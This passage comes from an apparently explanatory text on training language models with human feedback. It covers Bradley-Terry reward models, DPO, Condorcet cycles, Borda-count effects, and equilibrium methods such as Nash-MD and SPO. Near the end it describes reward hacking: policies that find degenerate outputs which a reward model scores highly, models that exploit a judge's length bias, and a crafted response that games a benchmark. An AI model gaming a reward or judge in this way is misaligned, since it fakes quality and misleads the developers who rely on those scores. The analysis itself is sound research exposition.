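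The method also worked for behaviour that had no reward function. A simulated cheetah learned to move forward on one leg after about 800 comparisons, which took under an hour to make. Human feedback was cheap too, since 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing time to train an Atari agent.

### How OpenAI trained InstructGPT

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained to predict the next word of text from the internet. They hired about 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

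1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers written by the model. A ranking of four answers gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. A reward model learned to predict the preferred answer in each pair.
3. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts from customers. The reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

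In the second step, let r(x, y) be the score for answer y to prompt x, y₁ the answer that the rater preferred, and y₂ the other. Training minimises the average of

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

The function σ is the Bradley-Terry formula, so the loss is small when the reward model gave the rater's choice a high probability. The earlier scores of 2.0 and 0.5 predict that 82% of people will prefer the first answer. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chooses that answer and 1.70 if the rater chooses the second. Each choice of the first answer widens the gap between the scores, and each choice of the second narrows it about four and a half times as strongly. These effects balance when 82% of raters choose the first answer.

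The third step maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y, and π_ref is the model from the first step. On average, the second term is a KL penalty of strength β. Ouyang and colleagues included it to limit overoptimisation of the reward model. They also mixed in some of GPT-3's original next-word training, because reinforcement learning had lowered its performance on several standard language tests.

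The best policy for this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

which is the rule that Meta's Diplomacy agents followed, with scores in place of expected payoffs. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to give either of the two answers above. With β = 1, the trained policy gives the first answer 82% of the time, exactly the proportion of people who prefer it. With β = 0.5 this rises to 95%, and with β = 0.1 the odds are over three million to one. In practice the penalty is usually weak, according to Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. A policy trained to the optimum can therefore almost never give an answer that 18% of people prefer.

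### What the preference score made possible

GPT-3 and the largest InstructGPT model both had 175 billion parameters, but contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, give or take 3 points. Contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3.

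For comparison, Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two existing collections of language tasks, most with answers that a program can check. Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the two resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. One likely reason is that question answering and classification made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

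These comparisons somewhat favour InstructGPT, because it had been trained to satisfy contractors' preferences, but it also improved on other measures. In tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tests for common falsehoods, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. It did not improve significantly on tests of social bias.

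Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, achieves the same aim without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the best policy in reverse. If the policy's probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), then they imply a score for each answer,

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)),

apart from a constant that is the same for all answers to a prompt. DPO puts this score into the Bradley-Terry loss and trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that DPO and RLHF are equally good with unlimited data and networks flexible enough to represent both the true reward and the best policy. If only the reward network is too limited, DPO can do better, and if only the policy network is too limited, RLHF can. Both methods make the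 same assumption about human preferences, so they share the problems that follow from it.

### When majorities go in circles

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, the formula implies that they prefer A to C by 4 to 1. It therefore treats human preference as a purely transitive game. But a group's preferences may not fit any set of scores, even if every member ranks the answers consistently. Suppose three groups of equal size rank answers A, B and C as follows.

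| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose three equal-sized groups of raters compare answers A, B and C. Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. A therefore beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by 2 to 1, a pattern called a Condorcet cycle. The scores that best fit these comparisons are equal, just as they would be if the raters had no preference and tossed a coin. Because equal scores favour no answer, reinforcement learning would leave the policy's starting probabilities unchanged.

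Bradley-Terry is only one way to turn preferences into scores. Liu and colleagues require only that when a majority prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score, by any amount. They prove that, if no vote is tied, such scores exist exactly when there is no Condorcet cycle, such as majorities preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In that cycle, A would have to score higher than itself. Without a cycle, one answer beats all the others, so we can give it the highest score, set it aside and repeat the process with the rest.

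Checking every set of three answers is enough to find out whether any cycle exists. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

Liu and colleagues simulated random proportions of the six possible rankings of three answers, and about 6% of these mixtures gave a cycle. More answers offer more opportunities, since ten answers contain 120 sets of three and 100 answers contain 161,700. For at least three raters who each pick a ranking completely at random, the researchers prove that the probability of a cycle among n answers is at least

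1 − c₁ exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. This approaches certainty as n grows.

A similar result holds when some answers are better than others. In the Luce model, every answer has a positive weight, λ. Each rater ranks the answers from the top down, choosing the next answer with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay between fixed limits, and the constants in the result now depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

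Cycles become likely in the theorem because a fixed number of raters judge more and more answers, many of them almost equally good, and chance decides the close votes. The theorem does not show that the preferences of a whole population are likely to be cyclic. In the Luce model, a rater places answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with each answer's score equal to the logarithm of its weight λ. If the weights all differ, the majorities among a large enough number of raters will therefore contain no cycle, so a reward model that ignores the cycles produced by chance is removing noise.

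The theorem also treats a single cycle as a failure. A hundred answers form 4,950 pairs, and a score could agree with the majority on nearly all of them. Cycles do more damage when they come from large groups that want different things, as in the example, and neither model of random rankings shows how common those are. (Equilibrium methods, which treat preferences as a game, can represent such cycles.)

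### How often real raters disagree

The contractors who trained InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, who contributed no training data, agreed 77.3% of the time. Both rates are well above the 50% that random rankings would produce, but the contractors still disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons.

An agreement rate does not show why people disagree. Raters would agree 72.6% of the time if they were unanimous about 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, or if, for every pair, 84% of choices favoured one answer and 16% the other. A Bradley-Terry model treats that 16% the same way whether it comes from mistakes that any rater might make or from the settled opinion of a minority.

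This uncertainty also makes it hard to judge how good a reward model is. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of raters from their training groups 72.4% of the time, and those of other raters 69.6% of the time. If raters chose at random on about half the pairs, no model could do noticeably better than 72.4%. If raters split 84 to 16 on every pair, a perfect model would reach 84%.

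The small drop for new raters suggests that the scores were not unique to the people who supplied them. But both sets of raters came from the same vendors, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure aligns a model with a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The instructions given to raters also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues told them to put helpfulness first during training, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations.

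More raters would reduce random mistakes, but not biases that most people share. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists several, including preferences for long answers, flattery and good openings. Scores fitted to choices shaped by these biases will reward the same features.

Few studies have measured Condorcet cycles among human raters of chatbot answers. Finding a cycle requires several people to judge all three pairs from the same three answers. InstructGPT's raters ranked answers, so a cycle could appear only when different people's rankings of the same answers were combined. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no developer of an open model has released fully open human preference data along with its collection methods, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check for cycles.

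*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of preferences between long answers to questions, tested AI judges on sets of three answers and reports cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These cycles are contradictions within one judge, whereas a Condorcet cycle can arise among people who are all consistent. But the two may be related. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a language model's choices may mix several consistent rankings, which would produce cycles when researchers pool its answers.

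Some developers treat cycles as errors to correct. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) looked for comparisons that formed cycles or near-ties, and corrected or down-weighted those that contradicted a reward model based on human judgments. The finished data agreed with human judgments in 93% of objective cases and 84% of subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human labels without this process. This is a clear gain if the affected comparisons were mistakes, but the process would also have removed or weakened any real minority opinions among them.

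### Why the average win rate decides

A fitted score can also contradict the majority when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. Every rater prefers B to C. The last column of the table gives the Bradley-Terry scores that best fit these results when raters compare all three pairs equally often, with A's score set to zero.

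| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The scores predict that 58% of raters will prefer B to A, although 60% prefer A to B. A policy trained with a weak KL penalty would nearly always give answer B. Because the preferences contain no cycle, there are scores that put A first, but the fitting procedure does not find them. Liu and colleagues use the same example, with five raters, to show that RLHF can miss a Condorcet winner.

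Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that if raters compare randomly chosen pairs and there are unlimited data, the fitted scores rank answers by average win rate. This is the Borda count from voting theory, in which voters give each candidate points according to its place in their ranking.

To see why, consider how the loss changes when one answer's score, f(a), moves a little. At the best fit the change must be zero, which requires

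Σ σ(f(a) − f(b)) = Σ P(a beats b),

where both sums run over all other answers b. The left side is the number of wins that the scores predict for a against one rater for each rival, and the right side is the actual average. A higher score always means more predicted wins, so the answer with more actual wins must have the higher score.

The ranking of A and B therefore depends on C. If raters compared only A and B, A would score higher. Adding C, which is nobody's first choice, puts B ahead because B beats C more often than A does. The ranking also depends on how often raters see each pair. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared each with C, A would be ahead again. In real RLHF, the pairs come from a model's own answers, which are not a uniform sample, so the Borda result holds only approximately.

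Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% who favour A claimed to rank the answers A, C, B, then A would win with an average win rate of 60%, against 50% for C and 40% for B.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

B may still be the better answer. It is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%. If each rater's first, second and last choices are worth 2, 1 and 0 points, B is worth 1.4 on average and A only 1.2. But if A is worth 10 points to the people who rank it first, its average is 6. The comparisons are the same in both cases, so we cannot tell from them which answer does people more good. Some collection methods do record how strongly raters prefer an answer. Lambert describes an early project at Anthropic in which raters used an eight-point scale between two answers, but the training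 data kept only which answer they preferred.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students about college. Low-income students benefit greatly from hearing about Pell Grants, a US aid programme, while other students slightly prefer to hear about something else. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 to the rest. It is worth 1.2 points on average, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so a reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons learns to score that answer higher.

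Income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context, which is information that affects the choice but is not given to the reward model. They prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons with hidden context, even with unlimited data. They also show that, under mild conditions, the fitted scores do rank answers by average value if people's departures from that average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Random misjudgments might satisfy this requirement, but the Pell Grant example does not, because opinions about one answer vary much more than opinions about the other.

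Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average value a method can lose. They assume that each user gives every answer a utility u between 0 and 1 and chooses x over y with probability

σ(k · (u(x) − u(y))).

The constant k sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, calculated for the population where this ratio is largest. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility that was possible.

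If each user supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(k/2) · (1 + exp(−k)) / (1 − exp(−k)).

For k = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 chooses correctly 99.3% of the time, and the bound is about 2.5. The bound increases as users become more reliable because their votes then carry less information about how strong their preferences are. A strong preference gets a larger share of the votes than a weak one when choices are noisy, but the two produce nearly the same votes when users almost always choose the answer they value more.

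For large k, the distortion of RLHF without a KL limit is at least about k and grows no faster than k². DPO has the same distortion as RLHF. An equilibrium method achieves about k/2, the best possible. When the policy must also stay within a fixed KL distance of a reference model, the equilibrium method keeps its guarantee, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with k, or exceed any limit that depends on k alone if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently.

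These figures are for a worst-case population, so they do not show that InstructGPT's users lost half the possible benefit. They also depend on the assumptions that one person's utility can be compared with another's and that average utility is the right goal. Gölz and colleagues add that the problem extends to leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, because fitting one rating per chatbot to different users' votes is also effectively a Borda count.

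### Keeping the disagreement

One response is to keep scoring answers but let the reward model record how much opinions differ. Siththaranjan and colleagues replaced each score with a distribution of scores. In one version, the network gives each answer a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the predicted chance that people prefer a to b is

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, gives a probability to each of several fixed score levels.

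To test the idea, they used a dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. They trained the reward models without data on which standard applied to each pair. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and recorded how often each model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The last column shows how often each model scored the more helpful of two answers higher when the prompt was harmless.

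| Reward model | Training data | Scored the harmful answer higher | Chose the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical distribution, ordinary use | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical distribution, cautious use | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distribution improved results only when the researchers used it cautiously, ranking answers by the first percentile of their scores. An answer that is helpful but harmful gets high scores by one standard and low scores by the other, so its first percentile is low. Ranking this way led to roughly half as many failures as the ordinary combined model, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points.

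The distributions also helped detect that the data mixed two standards. In the version with means and standard deviations, differences between answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when the training data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it covered both. A developer could use such a drop as a warning that raters are applying different standards, even when nobody has recorded which standards they used.

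This version still cannot represent a Condorcet cycle, because it always predicts that a majority will prefer the answer with the higher mean. The categorical version can represent some cycles, like those in sets of dice where each die usually beats the next and the last usually beats the first. Both versions use a percentile to reduce the distribution to one number before the policy receives it. Using a low percentile is cautious, but caution is not always right. For example, ranking by the first percentile would count against the Pell Grant answer if the users who dislike it gave it low scores.

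Training a separate reward model for each group avoids the averaging. Each of the three groups in the circular example has a consistent ranking, which an ordinary score can represent. In the 60–40 example, a chatbot could give A to the first group and B to the second, and everyone would get their first choice. But developers would need to know which group each user belongs to. Gölz and colleagues see no hope of inferring this from data without group labels when each person may have supplied only one comparison.

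Separate scores are also of limited use when everyone must receive the same answer, as with a public notice, because someone has to decide how much each group's scores count. In the circular example, giving the three groups equal weight again produces a tie, and any other weights favour one group over another.

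## Treating preferences as a game: equilibrium methods for training on human feedback

With a weak KL penalty, RLHF makes a policy give its highest-scoring answer almost every time, so a chatbot that writes fiction repeats itself. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked a model for short stories beginning "Without a goodbye". All three stories they print open with a woman called Elara who has vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold.

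### How training narrows a model's answers

To measure this loss of variety, Zhang and colleagues had models continue each of 100 poems 30 times. They turned every continuation into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then subtracted the average similarity between pairs from 100%, so identical continuations would score 0%. They applied the measure to Tulu 3, a 70-billion-parameter model whose developers published a version from each stage of training. The original next-word predictor scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and to 10.8% after DPO.

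More than half of the original variety therefore disappeared before the model saw any comparisons, so preference scores cannot be the only cause. The pattern differs between models. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two models that went through the same three stages. One lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning and regained some during later reinforcement learning, while the other lost most during DPO. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. After training, 40% to 79% of TruthfulQA questions produced answers that all meant the same thing.

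Earlier researchers mostly blamed the algorithms for this narrowing. Zhang and colleagues argue that the raters contribute too, because people like text that feels familiar. They write the reward as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y|x),

where r_true is the real quality of answer y to prompt x, and log π_ref is higher for text that the model already found predictable. The best policy for RLHF then gives each answer a probability proportional to

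π_ref(y|x)^γ · exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose two jokes are equally good, but the reference model generates the first twice as often. If α equals β, γ is 2 and the trained model generates the first joke four times as often. If β is a fifth of α, γ is 6 and the trained model generates the first joke 64 times as often.

To check that α is positive, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. The more predictable answers tended to get higher marks for helpfulness, and the estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model was used to measure predictability. This is good evidence that raters prefer predictable text, but some of that preference may be justified, since predictable text can also be clearer. The estimates also don't show how large γ is in a real chatbot, because they use the average predictability per word or word fragment,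 while the formula uses the predictability of the whole answer.

The missing answers are still in the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for five answers with a probability for each, it recovered about two-thirds of the original variety. In a separate study, people rated how different the jokes in a pair were on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time averaged 1.83, and jokes requested with probabilities averaged 3.01. Most of that improvement came from requesting several jokes at once, which scored 2.93 even without probabilities. Better prompts can thus work around the narrowing but leave the goal of training unchanged, whereas equilibrium methods change it.

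### The preference game

In a preference game, two players each offer an answer to the same prompt, and the player whose answer the judge prefers wins. Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that the judge prefers y to y′, and P(π ≻ π′) for the average of this probability when policy π writes one answer and π′ the other. The aim is to find a policy π* for which

P(π* ≻ π) ≥ ½ for every rival policy π.

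Such a policy always exists if the players can randomize over answers. The two players' payoffs add up to a constant, and each player can guarantee an even result at equilibrium because both have the same options.

In the three-group example, raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 2 to 1. The equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, this mixture ties when it answers A, which counts as half a win. It wins a third of the time when it answers B and two-thirds of the time when it answers C, so its average is (½ + ⅓ + ⅔)/3 = ½. The average is the same against a rival that always answers B or always answers C. If the policy instead gave A half the time and B and C a quarter each, a rival that always answered C would win 54% of comparisons.

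*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example to show that the equilibrium also responds smoothly to small changes in the group of raters. If 34% of raters belong to group 1 and 33% to each of the others, A gets the highest fitted score, and a policy that only maximised the score would always give A. If group 2 has the extra 1% instead, it would always give B. Between the two cases, the equilibrium only moves from 34% A, 32% B and 34% C to 34% A, 34% B and 32% C.

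When one answer beats every other (a Condorcet winner), the equilibrium policy always gives that answer. In the 60–40 example, RLHF failed to select the Condorcet winner, A. A policy that always answers A ties with itself and wins 60% of the time against either alternative, so any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to it.

This also means that the equilibrium does not generally restore variety. If 60% of people prefer one joke and 40% another, the equilibrium always tells the first. A policy that told the jokes in proportion to their popularity would lose to it. Changing the payoffs can't make a 60–40 split the only equilibrium, because in a symmetric game with two answers, either one has an advantage and is always chosen, or neither does and every mixture is an equilibrium. Researchers call the goal of reproducing such a split preference matching. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic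 LLM Alignment*, which *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) cites, covers this goal. Similarly, if a slim majority prefers the most familiar joke to each of the others, the equilibrium is to tell it every time. The chatbot for college students would still leave out Pell Grants, because 80% of its users prefer an answer without them.

If the equilibrium is a mixed strategy, the model must also be able to choose at random. *Sample What You Say* (2026) cites evidence that models trained on preferences do this worse than the models they started from, both when asked for random numbers and in games that call for a mixed strategy. According to *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), the failure is already visible in the model's next-word probabilities. Asking such a model to randomise is therefore unlikely to be enough,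 and training has to adjust those probabilities.

### Nash Learning from Human Feedback

The method of Munos and colleagues, Nash Learning from Human Feedback, has three parts:

1. Train a preference model on human comparisons. Unlike a reward model, it reads both answers together and estimates the probability that a person would prefer the first, so it can represent a cycle.
2. Add a KL penalty of strength τ for each player, measured from a reference policy μ (normally the starting model) and paid to the other player, as in DeepNash's training for Stratego. The resulting game has exactly one equilibrium.
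3. Improve the policy in small steps against an opponent that lies between the current policy and the reference policy.

The third part uses an algorithm called Nash-MD, after mirror descent, a standard optimisation method. At step t, the opponent gives each answer y a probability proportional to

π_t(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ),

where η sets the size of the step. Call this opponent m. The next policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

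m(y) · exp(η P(y ≻ m)).

In the three-way cycle again, suppose the policy gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, while the reference policy gives all three equally often. With η = 1 and τ = 0.1, the opponent gives A about 57% of the time and the others 21% each. Against this opponent, A wins 50% of comparisons, B 44% and C 56%, because C beats A, which the opponent gives most often. The new policy gives A 57% of the time, B 20% and C 23%. Further steps, made smaller over time, bring the policy to the even mixture.

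Munos and colleagues prove that after T steps the KL divergence between the equilibrium and the latest policy is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). Developers therefore don't have to store and average thousands of versions of a language model, as fictitious play or CFR would require. But the guarantee applies to the game with the penalty. Halving the penalty's weight, τ, brings that game closer to the original one but makes the bound four times larger.

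The strength of the penalty, τ, matters even when no cycle exists. If people prefer one of two answers 60 to 40 and the reference policy treats them equally, the equilibrium policy favors the preferred answer by odds of exp(0.1/τ) to 1. A τ of about 0.25 would reproduce the 60–40 split. With 0.008, the value Munos and colleagues used in their experiments, the odds are about 270,000 to 1. When one answer is more popular than the other, any variety in the policy comes from the penalty rather than the game.

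### An experiment with summaries

A language model has too many possible answers for the exact update, so Munos and colleagues sampled one answer from the current policy and one from the opponent, used the preference model to judge which was better, and adjusted the network to make winning answers more likely. They tried this on a summarisation task. On held-out human comparisons, the preference model's choices matched people's about 78% of the time at its peak, compared with 76% for a reward model of the same size.

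The opponent was a mixture of the current model and the starting model, and the researchers varied the starting model's weight from 0, which is ordinary self-play, to 1, which means training against the fixed starting model. They then used a much larger language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the summaries with those of a model trained by RLHF, on 2,000 samples per result.

| Weight of the starting model in the opponent | Share of comparisons won against RLHF |
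|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 | 14.8% |

The figures are accurate to within about 2.3 percentage points, yet they fall, rise and fall again between weights of 0.125 and 0.5. Chance variation in training may explain some of this. If so, the best of several settings will look better than it is. But the drop towards the bottom of the table is far too large to be chance. A policy trained against a fixed opponent won 94% of comparisons with that opponent but did badly against all the others, like the air hockey agent that had practised against only one program.

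Munos and colleagues write that they did not aim to show that one method is superior. RLHF and the game used different learned judges, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeking an equilibrium. The experiment also did not test how the methods handle cycles in preferences, because PaLM 2 preferred the policy with a weight of 0.125 to all the others.

### Self-Play Preference Optimization

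The reward in the preference game can also come from the model's own answers. In Self-Play Preference Optimization, or SPO, which Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) introduced in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, each round has four steps:

1. The policy produces several answers to the same prompt.
2. A judge compares them in pairs.
3. Each answer receives its share of wins as its reward.
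4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm makes answers with high rewards more likely.

Suppose the policy writes four answers and the judge compares all six pairs. An answer's reward is the fraction of the other three it beats, so three wins give 1, two give ⅔, one gives ⅓ and none gives 0. Each reward is a single number, but it depends on what else the policy writes. In the three-way cycle, if the policy nearly always answers A, C wins two-thirds of its comparisons and becomes more likely. Once C is common, B starts to win. A fixed reward model would keep giving C the same score.

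SPO trains only one policy, although a game needs two players. If two identical copies trained against each other, an answer would earn the same reward whichever copy wrote it, because the judge's preference for y over y′ is the exact reverse of its preference for y′ over y. The copies would therefore make the same changes and stay identical, so one policy can play both sides. This halves the memory needed and avoids the instability that often arises when two networks train against each other.

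The average of the policy's versions is guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, by the same regret argument used in poker. Swamy and colleagues also prove that when one option clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks roughly as one over the number of rounds, rather than one over its square root, so allowing for cycles does little harm when there are none.

The experiments with SPO used small choice problems and simulated robots, not language models. With three groups of raters whose combined preferences formed a cycle, SPO found almost exactly the right mixture of options for various group sizes. A reward model had to rank the options, and the policy trained on it usually chose just one. In another test, a simulated four-legged robot had to choose a direction in which to walk, and each direction lost to those slightly further round the circle. During training, the robot's chosen direction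 moved through full circles. Its average behaviour matched the expected equilibrium, but its latest policy never settled.

When the judge preferred whichever robot had earned more of a hidden reward, SPO learned at least as fast as the reward model. When some of the judge's choices were reversed at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks, because a reward model averages out such mistakes. A cycle in a small set of noisy comparisons may result from these mistakes, and a method that can represent every cycle will learn from it anyway.

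### Direct Nash Optimization with GPT-4o as teacher

Direct Nash Optimization (Rosset and others, 2024) also rewards an answer for its win rate against the current policy, but trains the policy with a loss similar to DPO's. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt the practical version and ran it on two small open models. For each prompt, the model being trained wrote five answers, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote a sixth and then scored all six from 0 to 6. The researchers used DPO to train the model on pairs whose scores differed widely, along with some pairs from earlier rounds. They ran three rounds, each with new prompts.

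GPT-4o also judged the results, comparing each trained model's answers with its own. The win rates below include a statistical correction for length.

| Model | Win rate against GPT-4o | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 31.7% | 2,237 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary DPO | 37.0% | 2,173 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Direct Nash Optimization | 45.3% | 3,786 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 41.4% | 1,873 |
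| Mistral 7B, original | 6.8% | 1,375 |
| Mistral 7B, Direct Nash Optimization | 18.4% | 7,506 |

The smaller Llama model overtook one with nearly nine times as many parameters, as judged by GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had also written example answers, rated the training data and supplied the answers that the models were compared against, so a model could score higher just by sounding more like GPT-4o. Tsai and colleagues cite a study in which judges favoured models trained on the judges' own output by about 24% on average. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the training data instead, the gain fell from 13.6 points to 8.4, perhaps because GPT-4o is a better rater or because it prefers its own style. In a separate set of runs, leaving out GPT-4o's example answers reduced the win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%, so some of the improvement depended on learning from a stronger model. The researchers ran each version only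 once.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from seeking an equilibrium. Scores from 0 to 6 rank the answers, so pairs chosen from one set of scores can never form a cycle. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how the method handles cyclic preferences. They also kept the final model, whereas the convergence proof applies to an equal mixture of the models from every round. Their experiments were therefore closer to repeated DPO on fresh answers than to solving a preference game.

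### Later variants

Since 2024, researchers have changed the game in several ways. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the players move in turn instead of simultaneously. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the game to image generators and also describes Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization, which replaces the single rival with several. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) deals with preferences that are not known exactly, and *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) with seeking an equilibrium when the model answers instead of during training.

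*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) argues that training must deliberately explore both unusual answers and unusual opponents. A policy that collects comparisons only on its own usual answers may never face an opponent that would expose a gap in its knowledge of people's preferences. KataGo's errors similarly persisted in positions that self-play seldom reached.

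### Costs and judges

Pairwise judging takes more evaluations than scoring. Scoring eight answers with a reward model takes eight evaluations, while comparing every pair takes 28. Direct Nash Optimization avoids most of these comparisons by rating answers together, but Tsai and colleagues still made about 126,000 requests to GPT-4o for one run of three rounds, which took 35 to 45 hours on four graphics processors. Developers of leading chatbots have published little evidence that they use equilibrium methods, so outsiders cannot tell whether the benefits justify the extra computation at that scale.

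Most of the reported gains for language models are also measured by AI judges. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) found that such judges tend to favour longer answers in creative writing. In Tsai and colleagues' experiments, Mistral's answers became more than five times as long. Correcting for length does not remove every weakness of this kind of test. In a study that Tsai and colleagues cite, a program that gave the same specially crafted response to every question achieved a length-corrected win rate of 86.5% on the same benchmark, though with a different judge.

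The preference game replaces the fixed target of RLHF with a changing opponent, and allows for cycles and mixtures that a single score can't represent. But the judge is still a model trained to imitate human preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) traces several biases of preference models back to their training data, and comparing two answers at a time does not remove them. If a judge always preferred the longer of two answers, the equilibrium would be to give the longest answer possible. An opponent that exploits a mistake in Go wins under the rules of the game, but here an opponent can win by exploiting the judge's mistakes, and the policy then has to learn to do the same to keep up.

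## Optimising against a learned judge, and whether human judgement sets a ceiling

Karpathy (2024), in *RLHF is just barely RL*, imagines training DeepMind's AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would choose the Go position they liked better from each of, say, 100,000 pairs, and a reward model would learn to predict their choices. The program would then learn to reach positions that the model scored highly, without being told who won its games.

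Karpathy thinks this would have produced a much weaker player, for two reasons. First, the positions people like are not always winning ones. Second, and in his view much worse, the program would soon find odd positions that get high scores by accident because they are unlike anything in the reward model's training data. He writes that the same thing happens with chatbots. After too much RLHF, a model may answer many questions with "The the the the the the", which for some reason gets an excellent score from the reward model. Developers can add such answers to the training data, but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

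In the Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, training on people's choices worked better than training on the game's own score in Enduro, where a beginner rarely scores. A proxy can therefore be more useful than the outcome when the outcome gives a beginner almost no information. This doesn't apply to Go, because every game has a winner.

### How the true score rises and then falls

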